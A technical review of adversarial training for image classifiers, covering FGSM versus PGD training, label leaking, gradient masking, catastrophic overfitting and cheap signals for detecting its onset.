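Latorre and colleagues therefore combine the gradients from several adversarial examples. Early in training on CIFAR-10, their method gained robustness faster than ordinary PGD training on networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a step that rescales values inside the network). But PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. Cevher remarks that the missing guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.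 So the evidence for multi-step training is mostly experimental.

### The early experiments

Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to ImageNet in 2016. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each with batches of 32 images, and replaced 16 images in every batch with adversarial versions. The adversarial images had a weight of 0.3 in the loss, compared with 1 for the clean ones. They drew a new radius between 0 and 16/255 for each adversarial image, because training with a fixed radius had made networks robust only at that radius.

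Their inner attack was a one-step version of the least-likely-class method, which lowers the loss for the network's least probable class, y_LL:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\big)$$

At a test radius of 8/255, the accuracies were:

| Test images | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
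| Iterative least-likely-class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Against the attack it was trained on, the network lost only about three points from its clean accuracy. The iterative version of that attack, which takes ten steps at this radius, reduced its accuracy to 3.0%, hardly better than that of an undefended network. Under the basic iterative method, it did slightly worse than the undefended network.

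Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this didn't improve robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suspected that they needed much larger models. At the time, one-step training looked like a reasonable compromise, especially since iterative examples had transferred poorly between networks.

Mądry and colleagues reached a different result on CIFAR-10. They replaced every training image with its attacked version, using a radius of 8/255 and either FGSM or seven-step PGD. They saw no need for restarts in training, since each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. For their wider network, the accuracies were:

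| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

When tested with FGSM, the FGSM-trained network is 39 points more accurate than the PGD-trained network, but PGD makes it misclassify every image it got right. Testing only with FGSM would therefore lead to choosing the wrong network. Comparing training losses would lead to the same mistake, because the FGSM-trained network's loss on FGSM examples was 0.0056, about a quarter of the PGD-trained network's loss of 0.0218 on PGD examples.

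### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network also classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. A real attack should never raise accuracy, so something other than robustness must explain the 95.1%. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. After training on FGSM examples, their network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of FGSM images at radius 8/255.

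FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. Take a two-class linear model in which a high score Σ wᵢxᵢ means class 1. FGSM adds −ε sign(w) to every class-1 image to lower its score, and +ε sign(w) to every class-2 image to raise it. The linear model cannot exploit these patterns, because they always move the score toward the wrong class. A deep network can recognise each pattern and output the class that goes with it.

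Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. They re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Nobody had noticed the leak because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

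For FGSM, Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's predicted class instead of the true label. This prevents label leaking in a test, but the variant worked poorly for training. After 90,000 updates, a network trained on it had 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at radius 8/255, only slightly above the 37.9% of a network without adversarial training. Training on attacks that targeted the least likely class gave 76.2%, and targeting a random class gave 76.5%, with clean accuracy above 76% in both cases. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their changes are more varied and harder to predict.

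Label leaking cannot fully explain the failure of FGSM training, though Mądry and colleagues blamed it. The ImageNet network with only 3.0% accuracy under the iterative attack had been trained on least-likely-class examples, which do not use the true label. Its accuracy on those examples was below its clean accuracy, as it should be without label leaking.

### Gradient masking and the degenerate minimum

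Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the remaining failure to the training objective. One-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at a single point:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x_{\text{FGSM}},\, y)\big]$$

The weights affect this quantity in two ways. They determine the loss at the attacked image, and they also determine where the attacked image lies, because FGSM computes it from the network's gradient. Training can therefore reach a low value by making the loss low throughout the region, which is real robustness. It can also reach one by making the slope at the clean image misleading, so that FGSM steps to a harmless point:

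$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate global minimum. It scores the same on the training objective as real robustness. Once training reaches it, the loss on the attacked images is close to zero, so further training does little to move the weights away. Adversarial examples still exist, but they are hard to find with a single gradient step because the model's gradients no longer point to them. This is called gradient masking.

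A very small distortion of the loss is enough to make FGSM step in the wrong direction. Suppose one coordinate can change by an amount d between −0.3 and 0.3, and the loss is 1 + 3d except in a tiny ripple around d = 0, where it slopes downwards. FGSM computes the slope inside the ripple and moves to d = −0.3, where the loss is 0.1. The maximum is 1.9, at d = 0.3. An attack that first jumps by 0.15 in a random direction lands outside the ripple, where the loss slopes upwards, and then moves up by 0.15. Half the time it ends at d = 0.3, and otherwise it returns to d = 0, where the loss is about 1.

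Tramèr and colleagues looked for such distortions in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached. On the adversarially trained version, it reached 7%. The changes that the two attacks made to an image also had less similar directions, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.02 instead of 0.13. The trained network's gradients were larger, 0.17 on average against 0.10, so the loss had not merely become flat near the images. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp curvature close to the clean image.

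Huang and colleagues found the same kind of curvature on CIFAR-10 by measuring how much the gradient changes between a clean image and its FGSM example. The change stayed small throughout PGD training but surged during FGSM training, just as accuracy against PGD attacks suddenly dropped.

### Transferred examples and a random first step

Adversarial examples computed on other networks should do little harm to a network that one-step training has made robust, but they could still fool it if training only spoiled its gradients, since the attacker doesn't need those gradients. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images at radius 16/256. They also tried taking a small random step before the gradient step, using half the radius for each. All the attacks in the table target the least likely class, and the figures are error rates, so higher means a more successful attack.

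| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | One-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step, computed on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

For the ordinary network, an attack on its own gradients works much better than a transferred one. For the one-step-trained network, the transferred attack works better, even though an attacker who knows the weights has strictly more information. The random step raises this network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8% using only one gradient computation, so most of the network's apparent robustness depended on where the attack computed the gradient.

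The random step even beats two gradient steps on this network. In the one-coordinate example, an attack with two steps of 0.15 follows the ripple to d = −0.15 and then returns to 0, so it never reaches the maximum. An attack that starts with a random step reaches it half the time.

The transfer results suggest that one-step training weakened the FGSM attacks computed from the network's gradients, rather than only teaching the network to resist them. One-step examples computed on ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4, which had no defence, an error rate of 39.2%, while those computed on the one-step-trained network gave it an error rate of only 31.1%.

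The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues show this more clearly. An ordinary wide network had 75.8% accuracy on FGSM examples made from the FGSM-trained one, but 21.3% on those made from another ordinary copy. The FGSM-trained network had 95.1% accuracy on its own FGSM examples but only 53.7% on those made from an ordinary network.

That network, however, kept 95.0% accuracy when Mądry and colleagues added a small random step before FGSM, but its accuracy was 0.0% under PGD. A large drop after a random step is therefore good evidence of gradient masking, but the lack of one does not indicate that a network is robust.

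Adding the random step to training did not solve the problem at first either. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples made this way and reached over 90% accuracy against the same attack, but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Later researchers made one-step training with a random start work by tuning its step sizes and stopping training early.

Multi-step training can also mask gradients, at least for kinds of attack not used in training. The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these acted as a threshold on single pixels. A pixel that stays below the threshold after any allowed change has no effect on the output, so its gradient is zero. When they switched to limiting the Euclidean length of the change, PGD failed to find adversarial examples even for changes large enough to alter the true digit. An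 attack that uses only the network's decisions, without gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile than the PGD results suggested.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, keeps the low-compute one-step attack but generates some of the examples on a few additional networks, which are pretrained and stay fixed. For each batch, the program picks either the current network or one of the fixed ones and computes the attack on it. Updates to the current network cannot weaken examples that come from a fixed one, so training can lower the loss on them only by making the current network classify them correctly.

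They tested the method on ImageNet with attacks transferred from three networks that were not used in training. The last column gives the error rate under the most successful of these attacks.

| Network and training | Clean error | One-step attack on the network itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, one-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
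| Inception ResNet v2, one-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble networks look worse under the direct one-step attack and better under transferred ones, as expected if their gradients now better indicate how the loss changes. Consistent with this, the one-step attack on the ensemble-trained Inception v3 in the table reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%. Two gradient steps were also again more effective than a random step followed by one gradient step, as they are on ordinary networks.

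The method did not make models robust to an attacker who knows the weights. Iterative attacks and attacks with a random first step succeeded about as often as they had after ordinary one-step training. The method did well against transferred attacks at first, and the Inception ResNet v2 model placed first among 70 submissions in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition. Stronger transfer methods later cut that model's accuracy to 22% at radius 16/255. In an April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that multi-step training had since worked on ImageNet and superseded their results.

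### When one step sufficed and many steps failed

These failures occurred at radii where the loss can curve a great deal. Mądry and colleagues found FGSM a reasonable training attack at smaller radii, because the loss was often linear enough for it to find examples close to those of PGD. One-step training can work for a while even at larger radii. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that Cevher reports, the best checkpoint of an FGSM-trained network had 42.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 46.7% for PGD training. By the last checkpoint, accuracy was 1.5% for the FGSM-trained network and 39.9% for PGD training.

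A stronger inner attack also requires a larger network. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Ordinary training produced an accurate classifier even at small sizes, but PGD training made the small networks predict the same class for every image. On CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in their narrower network and 7.9 in the wider one. The narrower network's final training loss was 1.11, about fifty times that of the wider one.

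Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain how a constant answer can become the best one available. Consider a model with one weight and the input x = 1, whose loss is log(1 + exp(θx)). Without an attack, training makes θ more and more negative. With an attack of radius ε, the worst-case loss is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon}\log\big(1+e^{\theta(1+\delta)}\big) = \log\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big)$$

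For negative θ, the exponent at ε = 0.6 is 0.4θ, so the loss still falls as θ becomes more negative. At ε = 1.2, the exponent is −0.2θ, which is positive. The best choice is then θ = 0, and the model gives both classes a probability of one half for every input.

This proof covers only linear models, but Liu and colleagues describe a related failure in ReLU networks. No attack can change the output of a unit that always outputs zero, so adversarial training favours these dead units. If every unit in a layer is dead, later layers receive no information about the image and earlier layers receive no gradient. This usually happens when the network is narrow and the radius is large. Their remedy is to start training at a small radius and then increase it, without changing the strength of the search.

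## Recognising the collapse of one-step training

The FGSM-trained network in Cevher's comparison was fairly robust at its best checkpoint but not at its last. Such a loss is usually sudden, with accuracy under PGD dropping to about zero within one or two epochs (passes through the training images) while the network still resists the one-step attack used in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is Better than Free*.

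Robust overfitting is milder than catastrophic overfitting and also affects multi-step training. Robust accuracy on test images slowly declines while robust accuracy on training images keeps improving. In a PGD training run on CIFAR-10 in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), robust test accuracy fell from 47.8% at the best checkpoint to 42.5% at the last. Catastrophic overfitting is much faster and destroys robustness on the training images too.

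### What a training log shows

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a typical case with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Around epoch 23 of 30, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who logged only FGSM accuracy would have seen a large improvement. Until then, the average PGD loss had never exceeded 1.05 times the FGSM loss, so one step had been finding changes almost as harmful as those from many steps.

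Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. When Wong and colleagues trained with a random start, increasing the step from 10/255 to 16/255 raised clean accuracy from 83.81% to 86.05% but cut accuracy under PGD from 46.06% to 0.00%.

The collapse can come early or late, and it isn't always permanent. The table adds runs from three other papers: *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2020), *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026). All the runs use CIFAR-10 and radius 8/255.

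| Source | Training attack | Start of collapse | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM | Epoch 23 of 30 | 40.1% to 0.0% within an epoch |
| Pan | FGSM | Epochs 19–21 of 100, in three runs | 45% to 0.5% in one epoch |
| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | FGSM | Epoch 13 of 200 | Zero within about two epochs |
| Kim and colleagues | FGSM with a random start | Epoch 22 of 200 | Recovers in epochs 45–72, then collapses for good |
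| Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli | One-step DeepFool | Epoch 36 of 200 | Zero by about epoch 65 |

Whether a run collapses also depends partly on chance, so one successful run doesn't show that a training recipe reliably avoids collapse. Pan trained networks on CIFAR-10 four times with a stronger one-step method, changing only the random seed, and two of the runs collapsed.

### Inside the collapsing epoch

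A log with one entry per epoch shows only a cliff. Pan retrained an FGSM network and saved its weights every 100 batches. Across one such interval, the network changed as follows:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training-attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine compares the directions in which the training attack and PGD change an image. By the end of the interval, these directions were unrelated. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the steep part of the fall happened within about 75 batches. The cosine had already dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy fell.

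The network doesn't lose its robustness on all images at once. Pan attacked the same 1,000 validation images at every checkpoint, from the same random starting points, and counted an image as lost once PGD-10 fooled the network on it at three checkpoints in a row. Of the images that were robust at first, 16% were lost at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller margins, meaning the network's score for the correct class had a smaller lead over the next-highest score (a median of 1.02, against 1.62 for the others). A second network, trained independently, lost the images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48). But monitoring the low-margin images separately did not give an earlier warning of the collapse.

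### Loss of local linearity

Since FGSM is exact only for a linear loss, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random allowed point nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random change with each coordinate between −ε and ε. This gradient alignment is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the gradients at the two points are almost at right angles. It started at 0.85 with random initial weights, which explains why one-step training works at first. It then fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which the FGSM-trained network collapsed.

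Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a shallow network, with one convolutional layer and four filters, at radius 10/255. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so a tiny random change to the image switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find comparable filters in deep networks.

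Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it produces more varied examples, including some inside the cube instead of at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD-10 examples after moving every coordinate of the perturbation to the full radius, up or down. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD-10 examples, so training doesn't need examples from the interior of the cube.

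They proposed instead that a random start helps by making the change shorter. For step size α and d coordinates, the expected Euclidean length of the change is at most

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With the recommended step of 1.25ε, FGSM with a random start makes a change about 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM change. A shorter change stays closer to the image, where a linear approximation is more accurate. If the shorter length explains the benefit, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as a random start at radius 8/255. The results fit this prediction. With early stopping, plain FGSM with the shorter step reached 45.35% robust accuracy and the random start reached 45.60%, while FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%.

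Length alone can't explain the collapse. Kim and colleagues avoided it with a method that picks a separate step size for each image, but training collapsed when they gave every image the average of those sizes. On ImageNet at radius 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw training with a random start collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. This is the reverse of what the length explanation predicts, though they did not repeat the run with other seeds.

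There is stronger evidence for the broader claim that one-step training fails when a single gradient no longer describes the loss nearby. The gradient changes come slightly before the drop in accuracy, and collapse occurs in very different networks. But the claim does little to explain why training moves the weights to a place where the loss is so curved.

### Training at one perturbation size

Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fixed size of the training perturbations. FGSM with a full step trains the network at only one distance from each image, which doesn't make it robust at smaller distances. After a collapse, the network may classify both the original image and the full FGSM example correctly but misclassify an image partway between them. Multi-step attacks take smaller steps and can stop at these intermediate points.

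To count such images, Kim and colleagues define distortion as

$$d = \frac{|S_D \cap S_N|}{|S_N|}$$

where S_N is the set of images that the network classifies correctly both unchanged and after a full FGSM step. S_D is the set that it misclassifies somewhere along the line between those points, which they checked at intervals of one hundredth of the full step. In their CIFAR-10 run, distortion appeared in epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. It disappeared while the network was robust again, from epoch 45 to epoch 72, and then returned.

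In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern, which they call epsilon overfitting. They varied the size of the FGSM step used to attack a collapsed network trained at radius 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. With steps against the gradient, which should lower a linear loss, accuracy was high at −2/255 but dropped sharply at −6/255. They argue that a large, fixed step with little variety in size or direction lets the network lower its loss only in the narrow areas that the training attack reaches.

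Three results show that a fixed size isn't the general cause:

- The PGD examples that Andriushchenko and Flammarion pushed to the corners of the cube all had the full size in every coordinate, yet training on them did not cause a collapse.
- Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one step of DeepFool, which uses a linear approximation to estimate how far each image is from a class boundary and moves it slightly past that point. The size differs from image to image, but training still collapsed. No pocket of errors appeared along the attack direction. Instead, the attack's changes shrank until they were too small to be useful.
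- In their FGSM run, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw the distortion appear only after robustness had gone. They resumed training from epoch 12 and measured the network batch by batch. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero between batches 140 and 392. During that time, changes of 20%, 60% and 100% of the FGSM size all became less harmful. Only later did the 20% change become the most harmful of the three.

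Kim and colleagues saw distortion and the loss of robustness rise together, but they used a random start and a different measure, so the two runs' results may not conflict. Training with perturbations of a fixed size seems to determine what a collapsed FGSM network looks like, but it seems neither necessary nor sufficient for the collapse. DeepFool and FGSM both rely on a single linear approximation, while the corner examples came from ten gradients.

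An experiment by Teymourian and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their training method adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss and varies it randomly from one colour value to another. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, adapting to the curvature mattered far more than the random variation. Removing the random variation lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the curvature-based choice lowered it to 17.23%.

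### Drift in the weights

Pan studied the collapse by examining the weights. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, in this case by multiplying the old average by 0.9995 after each batch and adding 0.0005 times the current weights. The average reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, so an event lasting 75 batches hardly changes it. While the current weights lost their robustness, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10.

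This gave Pan a robust network and a collapsed one from the same moment in training. Write w for the current weights and w̄ for the average. Pan then tested networks along the straight line between them:

$$w(\lambda) = \bar{w} + \lambda\,(w-\bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Pan did this for 12 pairs, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and recomputed the training attack at every point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the lines from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robust accuracy, mostly at λ of around 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss was no lower at the collapsed end.

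If the training loss is nearly flat along this line, its gradient has almost no component in that direction, so training does little to push the weights back once they start to drift. This explains why the collapse usually lasts and why it is hard to see in the training log.

"Nearly flat" may be too strong. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of each label over the classes. With ten classes, the smoothed loss ranges from about 1.4 for perfect predictions to 2.30 for guessing. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is between an eighth and a fifth of that range. The jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run also suggests that the training loss can change noticeably by the end of a collapse.

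Another gap in Pan's theory is that it treats the drift as random movement with no preferred direction, which averaging would cancel. Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, where the drift has a consistent direction and gradually moves the average with it. In logs from 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights also collapsed in four, 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, they collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing. The line measurements are good evidence that the training loss barely opposes the drift, but they don't explain what starts it.

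### A learned trigger or forgotten features

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern, called a trigger, to the training data so that the network later outputs a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that one-step training creates such a trigger by accident. The changes FGSM makes to inputs of each class share a weak pattern, and the network learns to identify the class from it, much as in label leaking.

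They tested this by adding a penalty that pushes each FGSM change away from the running average for its class. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a random start at radius 16/255 ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50 without the penalty and 21.00% with it. Training with the penalty also avoided collapse in similar tests with other networks, another one-step method and CIFAR-100.

This is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation, but penalties with quite different rationales also prevent collapse. Some of Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the trigger account poorly. After a collapse, the changes for different classes overlapped almost completely. Changes within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. They respond that the trigger is weak and that most of the FGSM change carries no information about the class.

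Their accuracy figures are another reason to doubt the trigger account. A collapsed ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 correctly classified 39.40% of clean images, 47.41% of FGSM images, and 52.36% of images with only the random starting noise added. That noise contains no information about the label, so in this run the network seems to have adapted to noisy inputs in general rather than to label information in the FGSM perturbation. The trigger account fits better with the runs of Kim and colleagues, in which collapsed CIFAR-10 networks averaged 84.5% accuracy on clean images and 95.1% under FGSM.

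Wei and colleagues propose that the network loses features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. For each class, they recorded how much each feature in the network's last layer contributed to that class's score on adversarial images. They then calculated the cosine similarity between these contributions for each pair of classes and added up the positive values. A higher total means that the network relies more on shared features. After catastrophic overfitting, the total fell to 2.1. In a PGD-trained network at the same radius, it peaked at 25.6 and ended at 9.0.

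This evidence for catastrophic overfitting comes from three checkpoints (epoch 10, the best one, and one after the collapse), so it can't show whether the forgetting came before the collapse. Wei and colleagues also found much lower totals in ordinary training than in adversarial training, although they used clean images for that measurement. A low total may simply be typical of a network that isn't robust.

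### Which explanations are compatible

Weight drift and the loss of local linearity fit together well as cause and effect. The weights move in a direction that barely raises the training loss, the loss around each image becomes more curved, and a single gradient stops pointing to harmful changes. From then on, as Pan notes, the network is in effect training on clean images. That would explain the rise in clean accuracy, and it would make the loss of shared features a consequence of the collapse. The timing supports the middle of this sequence, since the attack directions separate before accuracy falls. What starts the drift is still unknown.

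The fixed-size explanation fits this sequence because it describes which changes FGSM in particular misses. The trigger explanation fits less easily, because a trigger requires the network to use the FGSM change, whereas the network can ignore a change that has become harmless. Both may happen, in different runs or at different stages.

Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contain unusually large individual weights, and that penalising such weights prevented collapse. Pan found that the change was spread widely. Restoring the groups of weights that had changed most (the top 20% by Pan's measure) raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Both findings could be right, since large individual weights could be scattered across many layers and the two papers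 used different radii. Neither finding supports looking for a single faulty filter in a deep network.

### The cheapest early warning

A useful alarm has to respond before robustness is gone, and it can't cost as much as multi-step training. Teymourian and colleagues propose a signal called PertAlign, which compares the gradient before the training attack's step with the gradient after it:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x',y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x'+\delta,y)\big)$$

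Here x′ is the image after the random start and δ is the attack's step. Suppose the slopes for two colour values are (1, 1) before the step. If they are (1, 0.8) afterwards, the cosine is 0.99. If they are (1, −1), it is 0, and the second slope now points the opposite way. For a small step of size α in direction v, the shortfall from 1 is approximately

$$1-\text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\|h_\perp\|^2, \qquad h = \frac{Hv}{\|g\|}$$

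where g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. The signal therefore measures how far curvature turns the gradient during the step.

Training already computes the first gradient to make the attack. It computes almost all of the second while updating the weights, and only needs to extend backpropagation by one layer to reach the input. Gradient alignment, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion define it, usually requires an additional gradient at a random point.

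In a CIFAR-10 run by Teymourian and colleagues, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, and the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated around batch 3,825. Gradient alignment dropped at the same time as PertAlign, and three other indicators changed later. At the common batch size of 128, a 50-batch lead is about an eighth of an epoch, so it is useful only if the training program checks PertAlign continuously and responds automatically.

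Pan's cosine gave a longer lead, 200 to 300 batches in three runs, but it requires a PGD attack each time it is computed. The two leads come from different runs and depend on where one marks the start of a gradual decline, so they don't show which signal is faster.

### Why a three-step check can miss the collapse

Wong and colleagues recommended running five-step PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. This check takes very little compute, and it detected the collapses in their experiments. Using even fewer steps is risky. Pan attacked a collapsing network with three-step PGD, using steps of 2/255, and measured robust accuracy rising to 86% while PGD-10 broke the network. When gradients are masked, an attack with only a few steps can stall where a longer search still finds errors.

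Several other obvious quantities also fail as early warnings. Clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack both tend to rise during a collapse. A sudden jump in accuracy under the training attack is worth checking, but by then robustness is usually falling or already lost. Pan found that the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy can reach 15 points in healthy runs. Statistical warning signs in the per-epoch curves, such as growing variance, appeared in only 3 of 11 runs that collapsed.

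### A monitoring procedure

These results suggest using a signal that costs almost nothing on every batch, and a stronger attack at regular intervals:

1. On every batch, log the mean PertAlign, the training loss and the accuracy under the training attack. Compare PertAlign with its own recent average, since its healthy level differs between datasets.
2. Every 50 batches, attack one batch of held-out images with PGD-10 and log the cosine between its changes and those of the training attack. One-step training takes two forward-backward passes per batch, so this adds about 10% to the compute. To save most of that, run this check only when PertAlign starts to fall.
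3. After every epoch, measure clean accuracy, FGSM accuracy and PGD-10 accuracy on the same 1,000 held-out images.
4. Save the weights often enough to return to a point before the alarm, and keep the best checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy.
5. When an alarm goes off, pause training and run PGD with more steps and several restarts before deciding whether to continue.

For the per-epoch check, Pan's runs suggest raising an alarm when accuracy under PGD-10 falls 8 points below its previous best. Over 600 epochs of healthy training, it never fell more than 6.5 points below, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse was at least 9.6 points below. The healthy epochs come from Pan's own training method, so other methods may need a different threshold.

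The number of images also matters, because at 45% accuracy the standard error is about 4.4 points with 128 images and 1.6 points with 1,000. A single batch of 128 can show a fall to zero but cannot reliably detect an 8-point decline.

To label a collapse after the fact, Pan requires PGD-10 accuracy to drop by more than 30 points in one epoch and stay below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%. This criterion makes runs comparable, but it detects a collapse far too late to serve as a warning. It would also miss slow collapses such as the DeepFool run, which took about 30 epochs.

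The extra attacks used to check for collapse use up random numbers. Pan found that adding them changed which runs collapsed, so the checks should have their own random-number generator. Monitoring averaged weights also requires recomputing the network's batch-normalisation statistics for them, which Pan did with 4,096 training images. Without this recomputation, the averaged network performed no better than chance.

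Even careful monitoring can miss a failure. One of Pan's collapsed checkpoints had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The collapse was visible in the cosine, which was 0.055. In another run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 59.2% and the cosine was a healthy 0.854, yet accuracy on the test images was 25.6% under PGD-50. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution, which is puzzling because it never trained on those images. The only warning was a clean accuracy of 92.6%, about 13 points above that of the healthy runs. The final network therefore needs to be evaluated with a strong attack on separate test images, even when its training log looks good.

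## Making one-step training reliable

Monitoring for collapse can save a robust checkpoint, but it doesn't prevent the next run from collapsing. The main fixes change the attack's starting point, the training loss, the step size or the model's weights. They need to add little computation, because several extra passes per batch would remove most of the reason for using a one-step attack.

### Random starts and stronger noise

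The random-start method of Wong and colleagues is PGD training cut down to a single step: a random start within the radius, one signed step of size α, and clipping of the total change to the radius. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

| Start of the training attack | Step size α | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
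| Change left over from the previous batch | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 46.06% |

Starting the attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch works almost as well as starting from fresh noise, even though that perturbation was computed for different images. Wong and colleagues concluded that the attack mainly needs to start somewhere other than the clean image.

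They also concluded that random-start training is as effective as PGD training, but their own results don't quite support this. Random-start training reached 46.06% robust accuracy, close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training. But PGD-7 training reached 50.69% once it had the same kind of learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic. These speed-ups also shrink the time saving. Random-start training took 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and PGD-7 took 17 minutes with the same speed-ups, compared with more than 80 hours for a full run of the original PGD-7 code.

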